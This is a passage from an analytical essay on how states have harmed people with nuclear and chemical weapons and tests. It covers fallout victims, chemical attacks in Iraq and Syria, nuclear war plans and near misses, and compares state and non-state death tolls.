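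The Ministry of Defence planned to challenge the verdict but settled in 2006. The verdict stood, but the ministry won its argument that there was too little evidence that Maddison had not consented (The Independent, *MoD reaches deal on nerve gas death*). A senior prosecutor then decided there was not enough evidence to charge anyone over the tests, according to a press report in *In the Media*, from the LCCSA, a London solicitors' association. In January 2008 the government apologised and offered surviving veterans of the tests £3 million, or about £8,300 each (Statewatch, *UK*).

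The second inquest shows that a court can overturn an official account even after half a century. The inquest depended on a police force willing to investigate a ministry and on records the ministry had not destroyed.

### The Marshall Islands

Nuclear tests harmed many more people than the experiments did. Between 1946 and 1958 the United States carried out more than 60 tests in and around the Marshall Islands, which it governed under a United Nations trusteeship agreement that obliged it to protect the inhabitants' health.

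The worst case was Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test on 1 March 1954 that was unexpectedly powerful. The forecast winds had turned less favourable the night before, but the commanders went ahead. Fallout reached 82 people from the Rongelap community and 157 on Utrik. American ships evacuated the Rongelap people about two days later. In its first statement, the Atomic Energy Commission said that nobody had burns and everyone was well, although many of the islanders soon developed burns. Within days, the arrival of a Japanese fishing boat whose crew had radiation sickness discredited the Commission's account. One crew member died that September.

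In April 1954 Marshallese leaders asked the United Nations to stop US nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands. The Trusteeship Council, the UN body that was supposed to restrain the United States there, asked for precautions but let the tests continue. The United States was one of the council's most powerful members, and other colonial powers also sat on it.

Land, Bouville and colleagues (2010), in *Projected lifetime cancer risks from exposure to regional radioactive fallout*, estimated how many cancers the tests would cause among roughly 25,000 Marshallese. Their central figure was about 170 extra cancers over the lifetimes of these people, who would have developed about 10,600 without any fallout. A simpler estimate in 2004 had put the extra cancers at about 500. The risk varied greatly with distance:

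| People exposed | Share of their cancers due to fallout | 90 per cent uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| 82 from Rongelap | 55% | 28–69% |
| 157 on Utrik | 10% | 2.4–22% |
| Whole group | 1.6% | 0.4–3.4% |

For the whole group, the range corresponds to about 40 to 370 extra cancers. This is a small number compared with cancers from other causes, but fallout probably caused more than half of all cases on Rongelap.

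In 1986 the United States gave the Marshall Islands $150 million in what it called a full and final settlement for its nuclear tests there. A tribunal set up under the agreement later awarded more than $2 billion, but the money ran out and most of the awards remain unpaid. American officials rejected a request for more money, and American courts dismissed the islanders' lawsuits. An agreement that took effect in 2024 added a $700 million fund, which the islands can use partly for communities affected by the tests.

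### Semipalatinsk

The Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear tests near the city of Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, between 1949 and 1989. More than 100 were above ground. The first test spread fallout over nearby villages whose people had received no warning. In 1957 the government opened a clinic to study the effects of radiation on local people and disguised it as a centre for brucellosis, a disease of livestock.

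Bauer and colleagues (2005) followed about 19,500 people from exposed villages and comparison villages. They estimated doses from 20 millisieverts to about 4 sieverts. Natural sources give most people 2 or 3 millisieverts a year. Within the exposed villages, each sievert raised deaths from solid cancers by about 81 per cent, with a range of 46 to 133 per cent. Including the comparison villages more than doubled the estimate, probably because the two sets of villages also differed in other ways. Later work suggests some of the dose estimates were too high, which would make the estimated risk per sievert too low.

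Public protest became possible under Gorbachev, after forty years of testing. In February 1989 radioactive gas escaped from an underground test, and the poet Olzhas Suleimenov started a movement against testing that soon drew large crowds. The protests led the government to cancel most of that year's remaining tests, and Kazakhstan closed the site in August 1991.

Kazakhstan passed a compensation law in 1992, but the payments were small and inflation soon reduced their value. The people who ordered the tests were never held accountable, and Russia, the Soviet Union's legal successor, did not pay the victims.

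### Downwind in the United States

From 1951 to 1962 the United States exploded about 100 nuclear devices above ground in Nevada. President Harry Truman had approved the site because it was close to the weapons laboratories and, after the start of the Korean War, safer to supply than the Pacific. The Atomic Energy Commission repeatedly told people living downwind that the fallout was harmless, and in a 1957 booklet it advised them not to worry about it.

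Simon, Bouville and Land, scientists at the National Cancer Institute, attribute an estimated 49,000 thyroid cancers across the United States to radioactive iodine in the Nevada fallout, with an uncertainty range of 11,300 to 212,000. The total is far higher than for the Marshall Islands because small doses reached most of the American population, often through milk. Thyroid cancer is rarely fatal, so this is not an estimate of deaths.

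The downwind communities first turned to the courts. In 1984 a federal judge in Utah found the government negligent and ruled for ten of 24 test plaintiffs, but an appeals court reversed the decision three years later. It held that the law protects the government from lawsuits over policy choices of this kind, however careless, and did not find that the tests were safe.

Victims also struggle to prove that fallout caused their cancer. If fallout raises a group's cancer rate by a fraction *r*, it causes *r*/(1 + *r*) of the group's cancers, but doctors cannot tell which ones. Fallout is the likelier cause of any single case only if the rate more than doubles. On the central estimate, a rule that compensates only people whose cancer was more likely than not caused by radiation would cover everyone with cancer from Rongelap and nobody from Utrik, although fallout caused about one in ten of Utrik's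 cancers.

In 1990, Congress agreed to compensate people who had lived in certain counties and developed certain diseases, without requiring proof that radiation was the cause. But miners had to prove a set level of radon exposure, which was higher for smokers, even though many mines had no accurate measurements. Congress relaxed these rules in 2000.

The programme had paid more than $2.6 billion by the time it lapsed in June 2024. In July 2025 Congress revived it and raised the payment for downwind residents from $50,000 to $100,000. Congress also extended eligibility to downwind residents of New Mexico, eighty years after the first atomic test took place there, and to people exposed to nuclear waste in parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska. It still left out other places that received fallout, including Guam. Applicants have until the end of 2027.

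### Halabja

The Iraqi air force killed between 3,200 and 5,000 people in the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons on 16 March 1988. Kurdish fighters and Iranian troops had just captured the town, but most of the dead were civilians. The attack took place during a wider campaign against the Kurds led by Ali Hassan al-Majid, Saddam Hussein's cousin, who held almost unlimited power in the north. The attack fits the motive Koblentz called regime security.

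Iraq blamed Iran for the attack. The United States, which favoured Iraq in the war between the two countries, condemned it but suggested that Iran might also have used chemicals there. That May the UN Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons in the war without naming Iraq as the offender.

In 1931, Iraq accepted a ban on using chemical weapons in war. It broke the ban by gassing Iranian soldiers for years before Halabja, with little penalty, so it had good reason to expect none for that attack. In January 2010, after a foreign invasion had overthrown al-Majid's government, an Iraqi court sentenced him to death for the attack.

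### Syria before and after joining the treaty

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs outside Damascus. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to more than 1,400. President Bashar al-Assad's government blamed the rebels. Within weeks, under pressure from Russia and the threat of American air strikes, the government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed.

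The attacks continued in April 2017, when Syrian government forces used sarin against civilians in the town of Khan Shaykhun, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. Government forces also used chlorine, an industrial chemical that states can legally possess but may not use as a weapon. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for the Khan Shaykhun attack, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of the investigation's mandate. OPCW members responded by creating their own investigation team. By January 2026 the team had issued five reports identifying the perpetrators of seven attacks, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. The team blamed government forces for most of them and Islamic State for a 2015 attack with sulphur mustard.

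In 2021 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any country. The suspension had little effect, because Assad didn't need a vote at the OPCW to govern.

Inspectors could not properly check the government's declaration until Assad fell in December 2024. He had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now suspects more than 100 others. *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), a report by the OPCW's director-general, says that a team sent to Syria in May 2026 found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Samples from barrels buried elsewhere had contained chemical warfare agents. According to a United Nations summary of a Security Council meeting, some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta.

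The OPCW had traced chemical attacks to Assad's forces years before Syria's new rulers took power. Those rulers have an interest in blaming him, and they helped the inspectors find the weapons, but the discoveries agree with the OPCW's earlier findings.

In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that had never been filled, according to Defence24. It was the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. By November Syria had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, and inspectors had found more equipment that was probably connected with chemical weapons, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. JNS's *Dozens more Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the authorities have also arrested 18 suspects, including several former major generals. OPCW members have restored Syria's rights, and Britain welcomed the decision in the Foreign,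 Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

By May 2026, inspectors had settled only seven of the 26 questions they had raised about Syria's declaration since 2014. The OPCW says 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after somebody reported them to inspectors, and the Syrian army has opened an investigation.

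### Poisons for opponents

South Africa's secret programme, Project Coast, began in 1981 with the approval of the defence minister, Magnus Malan. A military cardiologist, Wouter Basson, ran it through front companies. The government said it needed protection against chemical attack in Angola. But in 1998 scientists told the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission that they had also prepared poisons to murder individuals and looked for ways to make black women infertile without their knowledge.

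The apartheid police's targets included the church leader Frank Chikane, who nearly died of poisoning in 1989. In 2007 former police minister Adriaan Vlok and a former police chief pleaded guilty to attempting to murder him and received suspended sentences. Basson went on trial in 1999 for murder, fraud and drug offences. The judge dismissed the charges over killings abroad and acquitted him of the rest in 2002. White South Africans had competitive elections and functioning courts throughout the programme, but most of its intended victims could not vote.

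Britain accuses Russia of using poison in a similar way. In 2018 Russian agents attacked the former spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. The same poison later killed Dawn Sturgess, a local woman with no connection to him. A public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Vladimir Putin must have authorised the operation. The British government also says that the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a Novichok-type agent in 2020, and considers it highly likely that epibatidine, a toxin found in certain frogs, killed him in 2024 (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, November 2026).

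Navalny's case is the closest to a test of how a state treats people in its custody, because he died in a Russian prison. Russia denies poisoning him or Skripal, but the evidence for the two Novichok attacks is strong because OPCW laboratories confirmed nerve agents in samples from both. The claim about Navalny's death is harder for outsiders to check, because Russian officials held his body and controlled the investigation.

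### Chemicals on the battlefield

The accusations over Ukraine concern enemy soldiers rather than people under Russia's control, so they bear more on whether Russia keeps its promises. The CWC allows police to use riot control agents such as tear gas but bans them as a method of warfare. The UK government's *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* says that Ukraine had reported more than 10,000 violations by October 2025, and that Dutch and German intelligence agencies had concluded that Russian use was escalating.

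In three reports, OPCW staff have confirmed a riot control agent in samples from the Ukrainian front, but they have not said who used it. Ukraine blamed Russia in a national report in November 2026, and Britain says OPCW staff confirmed that the report's methods met their standards. Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine of using chemical weapons. The physical evidence and the accounts of Ukrainian soldiers point to Russia, but Ukraine is a party to the war, so its investigation cannot replace an independent one.

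OPCW staff cannot open such an investigation themselves. The director-general told members in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) that only they could act on credible allegations. Sudan's army denies using chemical weapons in the country's civil war. Britain has asked the Sudanese government to finish a national inquiry, which leaves the accused government to investigate itself.

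### How late the answers came

The main official response usually came decades after the harm:

| Case | Responsible state | Harm | Main official response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 731 | Japan | Until 1945 | Court acknowledgement, 2002 | 57 years |
| Plutonium injections | United States | From 1945 | Presidential apology, 1995 | 50 years |
| Semipalatinsk | Soviet Union | From 1949 | Kazakh compensation law, 1992 | 43 years |
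| Nevada fallout | United States | From 1951 | Compensation law, 1990 | 39 years |
| Ronald Maddison | Britain | 1953 | Second inquest, 2004 | 51 years |
| Castle Bravo | United States | 1954 | Settlement, 1986 | 32 years |
| Halabja | Iraq | 1988 | Conviction, 2010 | 22 years |
| Frank Chikane | South Africa | 1989 | Guilty pleas, 2007 | 18 years |
| Ghouta | Syria | 2013 | Arrests, by 2026 | 13 years |

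The delays look shortest for Iraq, South Africa and Syria partly because the harm there was more recent. Victims of the Ghouta attack, for example, cannot yet have waited fifty years for an answer. All three governments had also fallen by the time anyone answered for what they did. A dictatorship that survives may never open its files, so its victims may not appear in a table like this.

Democracy affected the kind of harm governments did. The American and British governments exposed people to danger and lied about it, but they did not try to wipe out a town in any of these cases. Elections protected people less well if they could not vote, like the Marshall Islanders, or did not know what officials were doing to them. South Africa's white voters did not protect the black majority. Democracies were also poor at punishing those responsible. They eventually apologised and paid compensation,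 but none of the officials or scientists behind the American experiments, the Nevada tests or Maddison's death went to prison. Courts in Iraq and South Africa did convict people, after new rulers had taken over.

Courts helped least when the government could claim immunity, as it did in Utah, or hold the hearing in secret, as it did after Maddison's death. Publicity was more effective. Welsome's articles led to the presidential committee, and the Japanese fishing crew revealed Castle Bravo within two weeks. But publicity came only after people had been exposed to radiation, and the plutonium patients had all died before the apology.

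The committee therefore sought safeguards that would work before anyone was harmed. It found in 1995 that American agencies could still conduct secret experiments on people, in some circumstances without their informed consent. It recommended making consent compulsory and requiring prior approval from an independent panel of outside experts and citizens with security clearances, which could examine a secret programme while there was still time to stop it.

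## Nuclear risks that governments took on everyone's behalf

Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of the assumption that states keep control of their dangerous technologies, because one failure could kill people in countries that had no say in whether the weapons existed. Governments have taken such risks deliberately, through bomb tests and war plans, and accidentally, through false alarms and aircraft crashes.

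### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942 a few physicists met at Berkeley, California, to discuss how to build atomic bombs. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. That would release more heat and fuse more nitrogen, perhaps until the reaction had spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. The physicist Hans Bethe recalled, in an interview that Horgan published as *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he had done the calculations and found such a reaction "incredibly unlikely".

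Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller explained why a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere in a secret report in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. A fusion reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Hot electrons give off radiation, and most of it escapes because air is transparent to it. They compared the gains and losses across a range of temperatures, assuming the worst where they were unsure of the physics, and found that the losses were always larger. The ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at extreme temperatures, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air that far, and a further effect would drain energy even with a much bigger bomb.

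Their conclusion was less confident than their abstract. It said that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experimental data made further work highly desirable (Kent, 2003, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*). Bethe, however, later called ignition "simply impossible". In 1979 two physicists at an American weapons laboratory ruled out ignition of both the air and the oceans.

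The scientists were right, but nobody outside the secret project had checked their work before the test. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that they also had a motive to find the bomb safe, because the bomb would greatly benefit their country. He says the decision was arguably not one nation's to make, let alone a handful of its scientists'. He suggests that even in wartime secrecy, the project could have asked a separate team to repeat the analysis and another to make the strongest case for stopping. The public had to wait until March 1946, eight months after the test, for Bethe (1946) to discuss the question in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The government kept the full report classified until 1973, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

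Outside review matters because a proof of safety may contain a mistake. If the chance of a serious error is *u*, and the chance of disaster given such an error is *v*, the remaining risk is *u*·*v*. If *u* is 1 per cent, the risk stays below one in a million only if *v* is below one in 10,000. Ord thinks the scientists needed *u* to be under 1 per cent but doubts they achieved it, because American bomb designers later got the power of Castle Bravo badly wrong. The comparison is a little harsh, because the ignition report deliberately exaggerated the danger at each step.

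### Three chances in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported in a magazine that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than three in a million. She wrote that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

Kent cannot see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that figure, since the 1946 report contains no probabilities. He still thinks Compton probably said it, because Compton apparently never corrected Buck. In 2000 Bethe told Kent, through a colleague, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. There is no good evidence that the wartime project adopted a limit.

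The number is still useful for showing what such a limit would mean. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million means 6,900 expected deaths, only about 420 of them American. Kent compares such risks with the rules that protect the public from radiation. He calculates that a consistent limit on the yearly chance of global catastrophe would be no more than about one in 10¹⁵, even ignoring future generations. Probably no argument about new physics could be reliable enough to meet that standard. Kent accepts that people may never agree on a single number, but he wants them to debate acceptable limits before an experiment, with help from experts who have no stake in it.

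Scientists have misjudged such limits in peacetime too. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven, physicists reviewed the risk that it might create strange matter, as in Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" example. They thought theory ruled this out, but they also used the survival of the Moon to calculate upper limits on the risk. One limit was about one in 10,000, which they said left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the phrase after Kent objected. He could object because they had published their paper, which the Los Alamos scientists could not do.

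### A plan to kill hundreds of millions

In 1960 American officers combined the nuclear war plans of the army, navy and air force into one, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP-62. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) describes the plan as essentially a single massive strike.

Daniel Ellsberg studied the US plan for nuclear war as a Pentagon consultant, ten years before he leaked the Pentagon Papers. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* (2009), he writes that the armed forces would have attacked the same targets whether the United States started the war, tried to forestall a Soviet attack or responded to one. By his account, they would have held nothing back and would have bombed China's cities even if China had taken no part in the conflict.

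In the spring of 1961 Ellsberg drafted a question about how many people the plan would kill in the Soviet Union and China, and the White House sent it to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, in President Kennedy's name. He says they answered 275 million at once, rising to 325 million within six months. In a second answer they added about 100 million in Eastern Europe, possibly another 100 million in Western Europe, depending on the wind, and at least 100 million in nearby and mostly neutral countries such as Finland and India. The total was roughly 600 million, excluding anyone killed by Soviet weapons. Around a third of these deaths would have been in allied or neutral countries.

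A Joint Chiefs report from June 1961 partly confirms Ellsberg's account. *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), a post on Unredacted, the blog of a research group called the National Security Archive, quotes the report's estimates of 108 million Soviet and 104 million Chinese dead. (The report also put Soviet deaths at 54 per cent of 217 million, which would be 117 million, so it contains a mistake.) Ellsberg's higher figure included people who would die over the following six months, but even his figure for immediate deaths is 63 million above the report's total.

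The two accounts differ much more on Eastern Europe. The June report expected 2.6 million casualties in Poland, less than a tenth of its population, while Ellsberg's figure of 100 million was close to the entire population of the Soviet satellite states. Either the Joint Chiefs used very different assumptions for the two estimates or Ellsberg's figure is wrong. Documents show that American planners expected to kill more than 200 million people. The figure of 600 million rests on Ellsberg's testimony, and later accounts, such as the Arms Control Association's review of his memoir, take it from him. He thought the real toll would be at least a billion, because planners left out deaths from fire.

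The planners wanted to be 95 per cent sure of destroying every target that directly threatened the United States, so they aimed several weapons at many of those targets. The forces on alert alone would have used 1,706 weapons against 725 aim points. The National Security Archive found that a Russian city the size of Nagasaki would have been hit by three bombs, together 12 times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki.

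None of this would have kept Americans safe. The Joint Chiefs expected even a pre-emptive attack to severely damage only 42 per cent of the Soviet Union's strategic forces. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) reports that Kennedy heard in a July 1961 briefing that a Soviet surprise attack would kill an estimated 48 to 71 million Americans outright. Truthout's *Briefing the President but Keeping the Public in the Dark* reports that he ordered those present to keep the meeting secret.

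President Eisenhower reportedly said that the nuclear war plan SIOP-62 "frighten[ed] the devil out of me", but he approved it. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, was also appalled, yet the first plan revised under him remained massively destructive, according to the National Security Archive (2007). Both men had full legal authority over the plan but found it hard to change what a large military organisation had already built and rehearsed.

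### Who could give the order

A nuclear force has to meet two conflicting demands. Its weapons must always work when the leadership orders an attack, even if an enemy has just destroyed the capital, and they must never go off otherwise. Giving more people the power to launch helps meet the first demand but makes the second harder to meet.

In the Pacific, Ellsberg learned that Eisenhower had secretly authorised senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if they lost contact with Washington or the president was incapacitated. Documents declassified since then confirm that Eisenhower delegated this power, and UMass' *Nuclear Weapons*, a university page about Ellsberg, says that Kennedy continued the policy. Ellsberg also says that the Pacific commander, Admiral Harry Felt, gave the same authority to his own subordinates, though this claim rests mainly on Ellsberg's word. That would have been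 especially dangerous because, he says, communications failed about once a day between Washington and Hawaii, and as often between Hawaii and the western Pacific.

The Soviet leadership also feared that a surprise attack would kill everyone able to order a response, so in the mid-1980s it introduced a system called Perimeter. The best descriptions come from Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who worked on it, and from Western researchers who interviewed his colleagues. Leaders would switch Perimeter on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the links to the high command failed, a few officers in a deep bunker would gain the power to launch. They would fire rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

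Yarynich said that Perimeter's designers had considered an automatic version but kept people in the final decision, though newspapers often call the system the "Dead Hand" and describe it as fully automatic. He also thought it made war less likely, because leaders who knew they could retaliate after their own deaths had less reason to act on a doubtful warning. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter anyone. A Russian missile commander said in 2011 that it was still in service, though Russia has not released documents that would let outsiders check how it works.

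Ellsberg wrote in his 2017 book that the United States and Russia "each have an actual Doomsday Machine". He meant their arsenals and command systems as a whole, including the people trained to carry out the plans.

### Four close calls

On 24 January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, after a fuel leak. It was carrying two hydrogen bombs, each about 250 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. As it fell, one bomb went through most of the steps that normally prepare it to explode. A government engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969 concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The other bomb hit a field at high speed and broke up without a nuclear explosion.

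On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The American crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Washington had told Moscow what the charges meant, but the submarine's crew apparently never got the message. They were hot, exhausted and out of contact with their commanders. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, said the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo before a senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, and others calmed him down. Arkhipov said the greatest danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft fired close to it and the captain could easily have thought he was under attack. Both men gave their accounts decades later, and other Soviet submariners have doubted Orlov's.

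The false alarm of 9 November 1979 is much better documented. Screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a huge Soviet missile attack because somebody had fed a training scenario into the live warning system. Missile crews went on alert, fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and identified the alarm as false within about six minutes. The following June, a faulty computer chip caused more false alarms.

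On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Relations were very tense because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had very little time and had been trained to trust the computer, but he told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, that ground radar had detected nothing and that he did not trust the new system. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile launches. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him, so he cannot be given sole credit for preventing a nuclear war.

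### What the near misses can prove

Scott Sagan's 1993 book *The Limits of Safety* used accidents like these to compare two theories about dangerous technology. Optimists say that organisations can run hazardous systems very safely if their leaders prioritise safety, add backups, train people well and learn from mistakes. They often cite aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Pessimists, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, say that when a system is complicated and its parts affect one another quickly, some serious accidents are inevitable.

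Sagan expected the record of the American nuclear forces to support the optimists, but he found more near misses than he had anticipated and concluded that the pessimists explained them better. Some of the safety measures had caused danger. In October 1962 a guard in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing a fence, mistaking it for an intruder, and raised the alarm at nearby air bases. At one base in Wisconsin the alarm was wired wrongly, so it sent pilots running to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Three days later a test tape led radar operators in New Jersey to report a missile launched from Cuba. NORAD's 1979 alarm had much the same cause.

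Optimists can answer that governments have kept tens of thousands of warheads for eighty years without one accidental nuclear explosion or unauthorised launch. Each close call ended safely, sometimes because a backup worked as intended. At NORAD, for instance, officers could check the computer's warning against data directly from the sensors.

Close calls are weak evidence for either side, because nobody knows how close they came to catastrophe. The yearly risk is the number of near misses a year multiplied by the chance that each one ends in catastrophe. Suppose there were 20 serious near misses in 80 years, or 0.25 a year. The yearly risk would be 2.5 per cent if that chance were one in ten, but a hundred times lower, 0.025 per cent, if it were one in a thousand. The number of near misses is also uncertain, since governments hide accidents and some have released far more records than others.

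In 2008 Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, tried to break the risk of nuclear war into steps that can be judged separately. He counted three events in 50 years that could have led to a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, or 0.06 a year. He guessed that a third of such events would become full crises, that 10 to 50 per cent of those would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that 10 to 50 per cent of those uses would grow into full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives a yearly risk of 0.02 to 0.5 per cent. The method shows where people disagree, but most of its inputs are still guesses, and it leaves out wars that begin with a false alarm.

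War games can help estimate how likely a war is to turn nuclear. *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) cites an American study in which teams played out a war between the United States and China over Taiwan 15 times. Three of the games ended in a large nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. With so few games, the underlying rate could plausibly be anything from about 4 to 48 per cent, even if the players behaved as real leaders would. The games also began with a war already under way, so they cannot be used to estimate how likely a war is to start.

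Even small yearly risks add up if they stay constant for 80 years:

| Yearly risk | Chance over 80 years |
|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 8% |
| 0.5% | 33% |
| 1% | 55% |

Eighty years without nuclear war should make people only somewhat more optimistic. Someone who initially thought a yearly risk of nuclear war of 0.1 per cent was as likely as one of 1 per cent should now give the lower figure a probability of about two-thirds. For catastrophes that would kill everyone, the lack of a past disaster is even weaker evidence of safety, because nobody would have survived to observe one.

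Lewis-Jones regards deterrence as a gamble with humanity's survival that national security cannot justify. Governments could reply that deterrence may have prevented another world war, which would also have killed many bystanders, and that voters in several nuclear states and allied countries have repeatedly elected governments that support it. This is a serious defence, but it applies least to people in neutral countries, who could not vote on the war plans and did not know what they contained.

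### The arsenals now

Bostrom puts the Cold War peak, reached in 1986, at 70,000 nuclear warheads. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted about 12,240 at the start of 2025. Treaties and unilateral cuts helped bring about this fall of more than four-fifths. Russia and the United States held nearly nine-tenths of the remaining warheads. China had about 600 and was adding roughly 100 a year.

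The risk of accidental war has not necessarily fallen by the same proportion. The danger of a false alarm comes mainly from weapons that are ready to launch within minutes, which SIPRI put at about 2,100. That is more than the 1,706 weapons the American alert force would have used in 1961, though most modern warheads are less powerful than the largest bombs of that time.

New START, the last treaty limiting the Russian and American arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, required them to exchange data, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits.

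In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The two governments made no formal agreement before the treaty ended. President Trump called instead for a new and better treaty, which his government wants China to join. China has so far refused. Later in February 2026 Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. For the first time in more than fifty years, no treaty caps the two largest arsenals. Each side can still count the other's missile silos and submarines by satellite, but without inspectors it has no reliable way to tell how many warheads each missile carries.

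## States and small groups compared as sources of mass harm

Governments have caused almost all the deaths from weapons of mass destruction so far, but Bostrom's "freedom tags" would monitor individuals. Whether such monitoring guards against the right danger depends on how long governments remain the main source of these deaths.

### Deaths so far

These figures cover the main deliberate attacks with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons since 1914:

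| Attacks | Attacker | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Gas in the First World War | States | About 90,000 |
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki, to the end of 1945 | State | 110,000–210,000 |
| Japanese germ warfare in China | State | Unknown, probably tens of thousands or more |
| Iraqi gas attacks on Iranians and Kurds | State | Many thousands |
| Ghouta, 2013 | State | Several hundred to over 1,400 |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1994–95 | Religious group | Just over 20 |
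| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Individual, according to the FBI | 5 |

The low figures for the First World War and the atomic bombs alone add up to 200,000 deaths, while the two non-state rows add up to fewer than 30. Insurgents in Iraq also put chlorine in truck bombs in 2006 and 2007, though the explosions seem to have caused most of the deaths. Islamic State later used sulphur mustard. Even if the true non-state total were 200, states would have killed a thousand times as many people.

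A broader count would make states look worse. The table omits accidents and weapons tests. It also omits Nazi Germany's murder of around three million people in gas chambers, because historians usually treat this as part of a genocide rather than as a use of chemical weapons.

Still, two bombs account for more than half of the 200,000, so the totals depend heavily on rare events. In July 1945, the death toll from nuclear attack was zero. A single release of a contagious disease could make small groups responsible for far more deaths than states, and nobody could have predicted that from the figures above.

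### Rummel's count of killings by governments

Governments have killed far more people by ordinary means. The political scientist R. J. Rummel spent much of his career counting "democide", his word for murder by governments outside combat. In *Death by Government* (1994), he estimated that governments had murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, more than four times his figure for deaths in battle. He later raised the total for the whole century to 262 million, mainly because he came to blame Mao for the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1962 and greatly increased his estimate for colonial rule.

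Rummel collected published estimates for each regime, calculated a low and a high total, and chose a figure in between. Critics object that combining bad estimates does not produce a good one. Many of his sources on the Soviet Union predate the opening of its archives, and he attributed about 39 million deaths to Soviet labour camps. The camps' records, which historians could study after 1991, show fewer than two million. The records are incomplete, but few historians think they are wrong by a factor of twenty. Tomislav Dulić, who checked the figures for Tito's Yugoslavia in 2004, found that Rummel had relied on inflated sources. Rummel replied that one country could not overturn the general result.

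Rummel was right that his general result can survive large errors. If governments murdered only a third as many people as he first estimated, they still killed about 640,000 a year. Terrorists killed roughly 40,000 people in 2014, one of the worst years on record. Ordinary murderers kill about 440,000 people a year, according to the UN, but usually only one or two each.

Most of the victims Rummel counted died from shooting, hunger or forced labour, so his work is little help in predicting who would first misuse a new weapon. It is more relevant to the assumption that states will act with care. Rummel concluded that governments kill more people when they have more power and fewer checks on it, which is a serious warning about giving them a system that watches everybody.

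### What Aum Shinrikyo could and could not do

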